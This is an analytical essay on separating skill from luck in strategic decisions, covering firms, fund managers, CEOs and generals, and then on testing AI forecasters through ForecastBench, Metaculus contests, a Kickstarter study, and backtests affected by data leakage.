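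According to an article on this research in the Ivey Business Journal, the researchers used data from 1966 to 2006. They adjusted each firm's return for industry, year, size and other factors, sorted the firms into ten equal bands each year, and counted how often firms moved between bands. A firm in the top tenth had a 49% chance of staying there the following year. The researchers then gave each of more than 17,000 firms an imaginary ten-sided die, loaded to match these frequencies, and replayed the 41 years 1,000 times.

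Long runs at the top are far more common in this model than in one where each year is a fresh draw. With fresh draws, a firm's chance of spending all ten years in the top tenth is 1 in 10 billion. With the loaded die, the chance is about 1 in 6,000, so with thousands of firms, one could plausibly do it.

For a single firm considered alone, four years in the top tenth out of ten are enough to reject luck with 90% confidence. But so many firms have ten-year records that more than half of those passing this test would have passed by luck. To keep these false positives below 10%, the researchers had to require all ten years in the top tenth. A firm present for all 41 years needed 15 years in the top tenth, and the drug company Merck had 22.

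Henderson and colleagues concluded that there are more lasting high performers than their model of luck would produce, but that false positives are common enough to fool many observers. *Business Success Is Mostly Luck And Not Managerial Excellence* (2009), an earlier version of the work, reports that 45 of the 856 companies with 11-year records reached the top tenth in at least five years, when luck alone would have put 37 there. Perhaps eight of the 45 got there through something other than luck, but the count doesn't show which ones. The surplus is also weak evidence by itself, since luck alone would produce 45 or more about one time in ten.

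The researchers also checked the companies presented as models in 11 popular studies of success. They could classify 150 of the 228 firms, and only 30 of those met the stricter standard. Of the eight they could classify from *Good to Great*, one of the best-known books of this kind, none met it.

Their benchmark, the loaded die, comes from the histories of real firms. If good management helps firms stay at the top, the model counts part of its effect as luck, so a well-run company can fail the test. Polson and Scott (2010), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, used a different approach and a larger dataset of 645,456 yearly results from 53,038 firms in 93 countries. They estimated each firm's expected performance from its industry, country, size, debt and market share, then calculated the probability that its average deviation from that estimate was more than chance.

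Polson and Scott first treated each year's deviation as independent, and found that 1,076 of the 37,014 firms with at least five years of data had a better than 90% probability of lasting outperformance. But a lucky year can leave a firm with money and customers that help it the next year, so one piece of luck may produce a run of good results. They therefore replaced the number of years, n, with an effective number, n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ), where φ is the correlation between one year's result and the next. This reduced the number of firms above the 90% threshold to 262. By the same formula, if successive decisions had a correlation of 0.5, the adviser with a 60% success rate would need 459 decisions instead of 153.

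The nine success books that Polson and Scott examined discussed 209 of the firms in their sample, some as good examples and some as bad. Only nine of the 209 were among the proven outperformers. *Sustained competitive advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002), an earlier study, followed 6,772 firms in 40 industries for 25 years. It also found that very few firms achieved superior performance and that those that did rarely sustained it for long.

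For a few firms, a long record does rule out the kind of luck these models describe. Polson and Scott expect only about 2% of their 262 firms to be false positives. It's less clear what the record shows about anyone's decisions. Their ten most exceptional firms include Merck, the tobacco company UST and the maker of WD-40 lubricant. A patent, a habit-forming product or a famous brand can keep profits high for decades under managers of ordinary ability. Merck's 22 years at the top also spanned several chief executives, and the firm's profits don't show how much each of them contributed.

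### Fund managers

Investment funds offer much better data. Thousands of them compete at once and report returns every month, and an investor can compare those returns with what a passive portfolio, one that holds the market, earned over the same period. The passive return estimates what the investor would have earned without the fund manager's choices, and few strategic decisions have a comparable benchmark.

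Separating skill from luck is difficult even with long records. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) studied 3,156 actively managed US share funds from 1984 to 2006. For each fund they estimated alpha, the average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar exposure to the market and to certain types of share. They then subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns to create an artificial history in which no manager had any skill. They drew months at random from this history 10,000 times to measure how widely the alpha estimates would vary through luck alone.

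The economist John Cochrane explains in his notes on the paper that if funds' average returns differ by more than luck can account for, some managers must have skill. Before fees, Fama and French found a wider spread than luck produced, so some managers were better than the market and some were worse. They measured each alpha in units of its own standard error, so that short or erratic records would not dominate. The fund at the 95th percentile scored 2.04, against an average of 1.68 in the simulations, and the fund at the 5th percentile scored −2.19, against −1.71.

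Results were worse after fees. About 30% of funds had a positive estimated alpha, but most of these were just lucky. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, but about 90% of simulations in which no fund had skill produced a better score at that percentile. Fama and French thought that the top few percent included managers who more than covered their costs, but called them "indistinguishable from the lucky bad funds" in the same group.

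This is because the noise in one fund's record was nearly three times as large as the differences in skill between managers. They estimate that true alpha before fees varies with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. The average fund had 112 months of data, and the typical standard error of its alpha was 0.28% a month, or about 3.4% a year. If a fund beat its benchmark by 3.4% a year before fees, the best estimate of its manager's true alpha would be only about 0.4%. A manager whose true alpha was 1.25% would need roughly 270 years of results for the estimate to reach twice its standard error. Pooling thousands of funds shows how much skill varies, but it does not lengthen any one manager's record.

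Other researchers dispute how much skill there is. Kosowski and colleagues used a similar simulation method in 2006 and found that a substantial fraction of funds outperformed. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on simulated data in which they knew which funds were skilled. Kosowski and colleagues' method too often detected skill where there was none. Fama and French's method too often failed to detect it, because its random draws sometimes left funds with very few months of data, and those funds produced extreme results by chance. After correcting this flaw, Harvey and Liu found more evidence of outperformance than Fama and French had, but less than Kosowski and colleagues had.

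*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* classed 75.4% of US funds between 1975 and 2006 as having managers who picked shares just well enough to cover their costs. In Britain, *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) applied both simulation methods and found that 95% of managers by one method, and all of them by the other, did not outperform luck even before fees. If experts disagree this much about fund management, which has monthly results and a visible benchmark, a record of a few mergers or wars is unlikely to show who has skill.

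### How much depends on the chief executive

No benchmark shows what a company would have earned under another chief executive, so researchers divide the variation in firms' return on assets into parts associated with the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive. The last part is called the CEO effect. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of it was chance (Carrier Management, 2015). He found that it accounted for 17.7% of the variation among the 1,500 largest US firms between 1993 and 2012. When he replaced the firms' results with random numbers but kept the record of who had run which firm and when, the effect still averaged 13.3%. He concluded that only 4 to 5% of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance.

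In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) rebuilt his dataset and found a CEO effect of 18.0% with the real results and 11.0% with random ones. The method produces an effect even from random results because it fits a separate average for each chief executive. Their data had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms, so the method added 2,228 adjustable averages to a model of 20,348 yearly results. With random results, those averages should account for about 2,228/20,348 of the variation, or 11%.

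A standard correction for the number of adjustable terms reduced the effect to zero in the random data but left 13.0% in the real data. Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, which estimates how widely chief executives differ instead of fitting each one separately, gave 21.8% for the real results and 0.1% for the random ones.

This answers Fitza's statistical point, but he also argued that real luck can last as long as a chief executive's tenure, whereas the random numbers in his test were independent of each other. A new chief executive may benefit for years from a product that her predecessor developed. Quigley and Graffin concede that their model cannot separate this kind of luck from the chief executive's own effect, citing Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. They expect such events to cancel out over many chief executives,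 because luck can hide a distinctive performance as easily as create one.

That defence is weak because the CEO effect measures how widely results vary. If luck is independent of ability, their variances add, so luck that lasts a whole tenure will inflate the CEO effect however many chief executives are sampled. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect was almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the statistical method.

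Other estimates are much higher. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, put the effect at about 38% by measuring chief executives against the circumstances they inherited. Keller and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 on a much larger sample and again found a high figure, but their result would share any bias in the original method. *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, co-written by Mikko Rönkkö, used a multilevel model that allows one year's performance to carry over into the next. It concludes that the recent, much larger estimates are spurious and that the claim of an effect barely distinguishable from chance is also unwarranted. The most reasonable position seems to be that chief executives probably do differ in their effect on results, but that nobody has established by how much.

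The persistence of luck also affects how much one chief executive's record can reveal about skill. In Quigley and Graffin's model, differences between chief executives have a variance of 13.7, while the unexplained variation from year to year has a variance of 32.0. Averaging over five years reduces the variance of the yearly noise to 32.0/5, or 6.4, so a five-year record would be quite informative if the 13.7 reflected only skill. But some of the 13.7 may be luck that lasts a whole tenure, which more years under the same chief executive would not remove.

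Even a firmly established CEO effect would cover everything a chief executive does, including hiring, motivating staff and controlling costs, so a good record could reflect any of these. Studies of firms and countries whose leaders died unexpectedly come closer to showing that leaders cause changes in performance, but they also measure the combined effect of everything a leader does.

### Strategy in war

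Wars provide fewer cases than business, and the sides seldom fight twice under the same conditions. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2000) asks whether strategy in war is possible. He defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and responds to ten objections to its practicability.

One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which strategic gambles are reasonable, so people call the winners geniuses afterwards. For example, Churchill's decision to fight on in 1940 looks wise because Britain ended the war on the winning side. But he and his colleagues had placed much of their hope in bombing, blockade and unrest in occupied Europe, which did far less than they expected. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and the entry of the United States transformed Britain's position. Betts responds that evaluators should weigh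 the risks against the stakes as they appeared at the time. A strategy with poor odds can be sound if defeat or surrender would be terrible enough. But an evaluator would still have to estimate the odds in 1940.

Another objection is that war is too complex and too sensitive to accidents for results to follow plans. Betts accepts much of this but not the conclusion that planning is useless. Some wars are more predictable than others, and if war were completely unpredictable, no government could use force to pursue any purpose. For instance, the 1991 campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait went largely as its planners intended, whereas the American bombing of North Vietnam did not have the political effect its planners wanted.

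Several of the remaining objections concern people and institutions. Leaders have unconscious motives and limited reasoning ability, and they misread the cultures of the enemies they try to coerce. Armed forces follow their own routines and goals, and democratic politics turns coherent plans into compromises. Betts treats these as reasons to prefer simple strategies that leave room for error, and to be more reluctant to use force. He still thinks some strategies are better than others, but he concludes that any particular strategy has weak prospects, at best, of being carried out successfully. If he is right, a failed war is only modest evidence that the strategist chose badly.

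### Ranking generals by battles won

Generals fight more battles than wars, so an evaluator has more results to count. In a well-known story, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build the atomic bomb, what made a general great. Groves said that a great general won five major battles in a row, and that about three generals in a hundred did so. Fermi pointed out that if the sides were evenly matched in each battle, luck alone would produce five straight wins one time in 32, or about three times in a hundred.

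Ethan Arsht ranked generals more systematically in *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it* (2017). He collected data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia and borrowed a measure from baseball, wins above replacement, which compares a player with an ordinary substitute. He used a simple model to estimate each side's chance of victory from the relative size of the armies. A win raised a general's score more when his army was outnumbered, and a defeat lowered it. Napoleon came first, with more than 16 wins above replacement from 43 battles, over twice the score of Julius Caesar in second place. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander in the American Civil War, had a negative score.

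Napoleon's record is too good to be just the luckiest among many generals. If his chances were about even in each battle, 16 extra wins would mean roughly 38 victories in 43. A general with even odds would do that well about once in 8 million tries, so the chance of seeing one such record among 6,619 generals is less than one in a thousand. The case for Alexander the Great is weaker on this evidence. He won all nine of his listed battles, but a general with even odds would do so once in 512 tries.

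A general's record can be better than chance would produce without the general being responsible for it. The model adjusts for the size of the armies but leaves out their training and weapons, the terrain, the quality of subordinates and the ability of the enemy commander. Napoleon had large conscript armies and able marshals, and he could often choose when to fight. A victory could also weaken the enemy he met next, so his battles were not independent. Totals favour generals with long careers, and Wikipedia's editors are more likely to have written about famous battles than obscure ones.

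Battles are also the wrong unit for judging strategic advice. In 1812 Napoleon decided to invade Russia. He defeated the Russian army at Borodino in September and entered Moscow a week later, but the tsar did not make peace, and Napoleon lost most of his remaining army on the retreat. Borodino adds to his score in Arsht's ranking, which does not rate the decision to invade separately.

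## Forecasting contests as a test of strategic judgement

Generals and chief executives make too few major decisions to build up a long record, but forecasters can do so within months. In a tournament that ran from January to April 2026 on the forecasting website Metaculus, AI systems answered 297 questions that the organisers later scored, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. An adviser involved in four major decisions a year would need about 74 years to reach that number.

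Forecasts of public events also avoid the problem of the missing counterfactual. Each question has a closing date and a rule for settling the answer, and the answer rarely depends on which forecaster people believed. The organisers can therefore score everyone on every question, including forecasters whose views nobody acted on.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a ceasefire that happens, 30% to an election upset that does not, and 60% to an interest rate cut that does not. Her squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so her Brier score is their average, about 0.16. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

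The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters cannot improve their expected scores by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%.

### Tetlock's experts and superforecasters

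In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected Cold War analysts disagreed about fundamental matters, and he began to collect predictions precise enough to check. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which covered 284 experts, also found that simple statistical extrapolation was more accurate than they were. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on several. The most famous experts also tended to be less accurate, so a client who chooses an adviser by reputation may choose badly.

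Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011, he and his colleagues entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Each year they labelled the top 2% "superforecasters" and tracked their performance the next year. This helped separate skill from luck, because luck does not carry over to new questions. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, when luck alone would have kept about 2% there.

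Most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year, whereas strategic decisions often take longer to show their results. *Superforecasting* reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. However, it also reports that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier research fell towards chance at about five years ahead.

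Tetlock and colleagues examined much longer forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances of nuclear proliferation and of changes to national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. The researchers had chosen things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, whereas competition between firms usually changes faster.

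Nobody can yet score an AI system's forecasts over such periods. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares forecasts of whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040. Two commercial AI forecasters gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could share the same mistake, and the outcome will not be known for more than thirteen years.

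Forecasting skill in one subject can also fail to carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that an AI researcher published in 2021, shows the opposite pattern. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that its technical predictions held up but most of its political and cultural ones did not. A strategic decision about AI may depend on both kinds of prediction.

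### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs it. All the questions concern events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data, as Epoch AI notes. Each round has 500 questions, half of which are "dataset" questions that a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The rest are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

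The organisers convert Brier scores to a scale called the Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. Harford reports that by about September 2026 the typical superforecaster was scoring 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored just over 61. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

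In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others, too high to reject that assumption. This does not prove equality, because a test with few questions can also miss real differences. The institute said its results fitted parity better than AI superiority.

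Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions alone. The institute considers these a better test of human-like skill because they often concern unusual, one-off events, while dataset questions favour a machine that can look up a lot of data. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the distinction, pointing out that the market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which are not the kind of questions decision-makers usually bring to advisers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasts, but its objections deserve an answer.

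#### The human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment mainly objects that AI systems improve every month while the human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024. In that exercise, the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and revise them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future* raised the opposite objection. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member's, so a single AI system is held to a higher standard than a single superforecaster would set.

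Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds acknowledge in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the humans and the latest AI systems have also answered completely different questions. The institute therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. For market questions, it takes the squared error of each forecast and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, Dominus (2026) reports that on the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score on later questions was slightly better, at −0.0220.

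This method is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the average entrant's advantage varies with difficulty, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The small number of human forecasts matters more. The superforecasters' 95% interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016 and Cassi's from −0.0403 to −0.0055, so their true order could easily be the reverse.

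The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time", and it planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment answers that another single round would also become less reliable as it aged. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and real decision-makers choose the topics.

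#### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a system could score well by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Cassi's system compares its own forecast with the market price and reconsiders if they differ significantly. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the Brier score of an earlier version by nearly 0.01, more than half of the 0.017 gap that then separated the best AI systems from the superforecasters.

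The institute's scoring partly answers this objection by subtracting the market's error, so forecasters get credit only for improving on the market. Dominus calculated that in August 2026 someone who submitted the supplied price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so neither result comes from copying that price alone. But 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some mentioned them in their written explanations.

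Access to market prices affects what these scores imply for strategic advice. When ForecastBench's organisers ran their own basic models on market questions, the median score was 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%. A board considering buying a rival has no market price for the consequences of each option. Without prices, the leading systems would probably score much higher than the basic models, which lacked the search tools that competitors may use, but the organisers have not tested the leading systems both with and without prices.

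The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on past US interest rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the system matched but did not beat the market and that, according to its own explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

#### Many entries at once

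Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to the institute's survey who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Dominus estimated that about 90 of the 527 entries might have had no real advantage or disadvantage against the supplied price. If each of these had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, about two would do so. Two entries did look significantly better, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, but neither had a demonstrable advantage after a standard correction for testing 527 entries.

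Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve a more lenient test because other people had named them before the analysis. This is persuasive for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. It is less persuasive for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system for ranking high on much of the same data.

The institute waits 50 days before adding an entry to the main leaderboard to reduce the effect of early luck, but this does not correct for the number of entries. The highest score among hundreds probably still overstates the true accuracy of the system that achieved it. The best evidence against pure luck is that systems from several companies reached nearly the same level.

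### People and machines on the same questions

Metaculus avoids several of these problems. In its tournaments, ten professional forecasters (Pros) answer some of the same questions as the AI systems (bots) in the same season, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. The organisers choose the ten best bots using questions that the Pros did not answer, so luck on those questions does not raise a bot's score against the Pros.

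In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored 20.03 points per question below the Pros. On a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. Metaculus reports that by spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points in the Pros' favour to 2.37 in the bots' favour. The teams had 99 questions in common. If the true gap were 1.25 points, they would need about 830 shared questions for the interval to exclude zero.

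*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a closer result than in spring, with the Pros ahead by 0.26 points (p = 0.935). Those figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, nearly twice that of the spring result, so the true gap could be as large as six points in either direction. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

Open competitions give similar results. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, including first. Rankings change a lot between seasons, though. Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the humans in the spring Cup's top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. Together, the contests show that by late 2026 the best AI systems forecast public events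 over weeks or months about as well as the best people do, but they do not establish a clear lead for either.

### Picking winners on Kickstarter

Csaszar and colleagues tested something closer to a business decision by asking which new ventures would raise the most money. They used 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards new products. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. The evaluators made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the fundraising was still under way, and the researchers registered these predictions before the results were known.

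The models and the human judges all worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons, and the number of wins determined its ranking. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, gave them three comparisons each and pooled their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines.

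The measure was the rank correlation between predicted and actual order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74, and several versions of GPT-5 were close behind. The managers' pooled ranking scored 0.19, and the investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Gemini ordered 79% of pairs correctly. The paper gives the best investor's figure as 67% in one place and about 60% in others, but 67% fits that investor's correlation of 0.45 better.

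With only 30 ventures, these correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.87 for Gemini and 0.11 to 0.70 for the best investor. The researchers' own test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Gemini's score also probably benefited more from luck, because it was the best of about twenty models and the investor was the best of only three. The evidence for Gemini's advantage over the managers is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.001.

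A second test, on 26 further projects, included only models. Those that had done well the first time mostly did well again, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two rankings. This makes it less likely that the leading models were just lucky, but it adds nothing to the comparison with people.

The result also depends on the measure of success. An investor cares more about finding the few big winners than about ordering the failures correctly. The researchers therefore calculated how much money each evaluator's top five picks raised, as a share of what the five highest-raising projects raised. The managers' pooled picks captured 85%, about as much as many of the leading models, while the investor with the highest correlation captured only 50%.

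One project raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total, so every evaluator who captured more than 83% of that total must have picked it. Much of the difference between good and bad evaluators on this measure may therefore depend on whether they picked this one project.

The humans were not the strongest possible opponents either. The managers earned $7.50 plus a small chance of a bonus, and the three investors were current students or recent graduates, though they had professional experience. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows who the world's best strategic evaluator is or how to find out. Their study is good evidence that 2025 AI models could screen ventures from short descriptions better than a crowd of managers.

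Fundraising on Kickstarter ends within weeks, and a successful campaign does not guarantee a successful company. The evaluators also had no influence on the outcomes, whereas a company that buys one of these ventures would have to integrate it and respond to rivals. The researchers leave both tasks for future work.

### From forecasting to advising

An adviser has to predict what an action would change, which an accurate forecast does not necessarily reveal. Suppose a company will soon learn whether its new product has succeeded, and success and failure are equally likely. If the product fails, there is an 80% chance that the company will buy a rival. If it succeeds, the chance is 20%. Buying the rival always raises the chance of a profitable year by ten percentage points:

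| Chance of a profitable year | Product succeeds | Product fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Company buys the rival** | 90% | 40% |
| **Company does not buy** | 80% | 30% |

Most purchases follow a failed product, so the correct conditional forecast of a profitable year is 50% if the company buys (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) and 70% if it does not (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). A board that treated these forecasts as advice would reject the purchase, even though buying raises the chance of a profitable year whether or not the product failed.

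Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of the economy after a Democratic victory does not isolate the effect of voting for them. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told him that one could make a separate forecast for each combination of relevant background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. In the earlier product-launch example, the result of the launch is the only condition needed to reveal the ten-point benefit, but in a real decision nobody can be sure that the list of conditions is complete.

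AI systems may also be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the institute found this in tests around late 2025, and that in November 2026 its staff still thought AI systems were behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They were preparing a new benchmark and using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study the problem. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible in politics or business.

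Outside a game, a conditional forecast resolves only if someone takes the option it describes, as in decision markets. An adviser who forecasts the results of five options for each of 20 decisions makes 100 forecasts, but only 20 of them can be scored. Those 20 will tend to look too optimistic, because the board is more likely to choose an option the adviser has overestimated. Researchers can check whether an adviser's forecasts are consistent with one another before any of them resolve, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

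More accurate forecasts do not always lead to better advice, because a decision may depend on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Suppose a project costs 3 and returns 10 if it succeeds, so it is worth doing if its chance of success exceeds 30%. If the true chance is 35%, an adviser who says 25% is closer to the truth than one who says 60% and will have the better expected Brier score, but only the second would recommend the project. Scores averaged over hundreds of unrelated questions do not show how often an adviser's estimates fall on the wrong side of such thresholds.

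Contests also supply the questions, whereas strategists have to work out which options to consider. de Neufville argues that decision-makers have little use for the probability of one outcome alone, because they also need to know why it is likely and what would change it. He thinks AI could help by exploring many alternatives quickly and cheaply. That would still leave the task of thinking of a good option. Csaszar and colleagues limit their conclusion to evaluating ventures, and entrepreneurs had already devised all 30 ventures in their tournament. An adviser who ranks options badly but suggests a good new one may be more useful than one who perfectly ranks a set of poor options.

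## Tests that replay past decisions

Forecasting contests can't be scored until the events happen, but the results of thousands of past decisions are already known. In one afternoon, an evaluator could give an AI adviser the papers that Intel's managers had in 1985, ask it what to do, and compare its answer with what followed. In such a replay, or backtest, the adviser also has to recommend a decision instead of estimating a probability, so it has to devise options and weigh them.

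A fair replay needs an adviser who does not know how the decision turned out. Current language models learn from text written up to a recent cutoff date, and that text describes most famous decisions and their results. Data leakage occurs when a model's training data or the test material contains facts from after the date of the decision.

### What the model remembers

The best evidence on leakage comes from finance, where researchers have long tested trading strategies on old prices. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three models 2,000 questions about the stock market in 2022 and early 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. Average accuracy was between 85% and 93%, depending on the type of question. The researchers then ran five trading systems built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The systems' Sharpe ratios, which measure return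 relative to risk, were 51–62% lower in late 2024 than in mid-2021, although the market rose by about 13% in both periods.

The drop suggests that the systems had been remembering past prices, but *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that comparing scores before and after a cutoff cannot prove this. A model's legitimate knowledge also goes stale after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, a pattern that auditors interpret as leakage.

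An evaluator therefore cannot tell from scores alone how much leaked facts helped a model. If its average squared error on old questions is 0.10, its error without leaked facts could have been anything from 0.10 to 1, and asking more questions would not narrow that range. Even a vague memory of an outcome can reduce the error substantially. Suppose a forecaster without leaked facts gives a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

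To measure leakage, an evaluator needs an outside reference, such as a similar model that cannot have seen the answers. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. The models judged whether about 61,000 headlines were good or bad news for a company, and a simulated portfolio traded shares based on those judgments. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each model judged only headlines from the year after its cutoff, and 3.65, about 14% higher, when the 2024 model judged all the headlines. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) also found only modest bias in a similar test.

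Leakage is probably worse for strategic decisions than for daily share movements, because far more has been written about the result of an event like the Normandy landings than about a share's movement on one day. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what they could have known before 2023. This instruction closed 48% of the gap between scores on questions whose answers the models could have memorised and scores on later questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than the others. About 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so an evaluator who checked it for anachronisms would have missed the leak.

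Some of that gap could come from stale knowledge rather than memorised answers, but the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Memorised answers most likely explain its lead on the earlier questions, though its later training data also gave it more background knowledge.

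Another remedy is to disguise the case. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) describes "entity neutering", in which a language model repeatedly strips identifying details from a text. This may work for a headline about quarterly profits. But a superpower that finds its rival's missiles on an island near its coast is recognisably the United States in 1962, and an adviser needs those details to give sensible advice. According to earlier research reviewed in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), masking is unreliable even for economic data.

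### What the test material gives away

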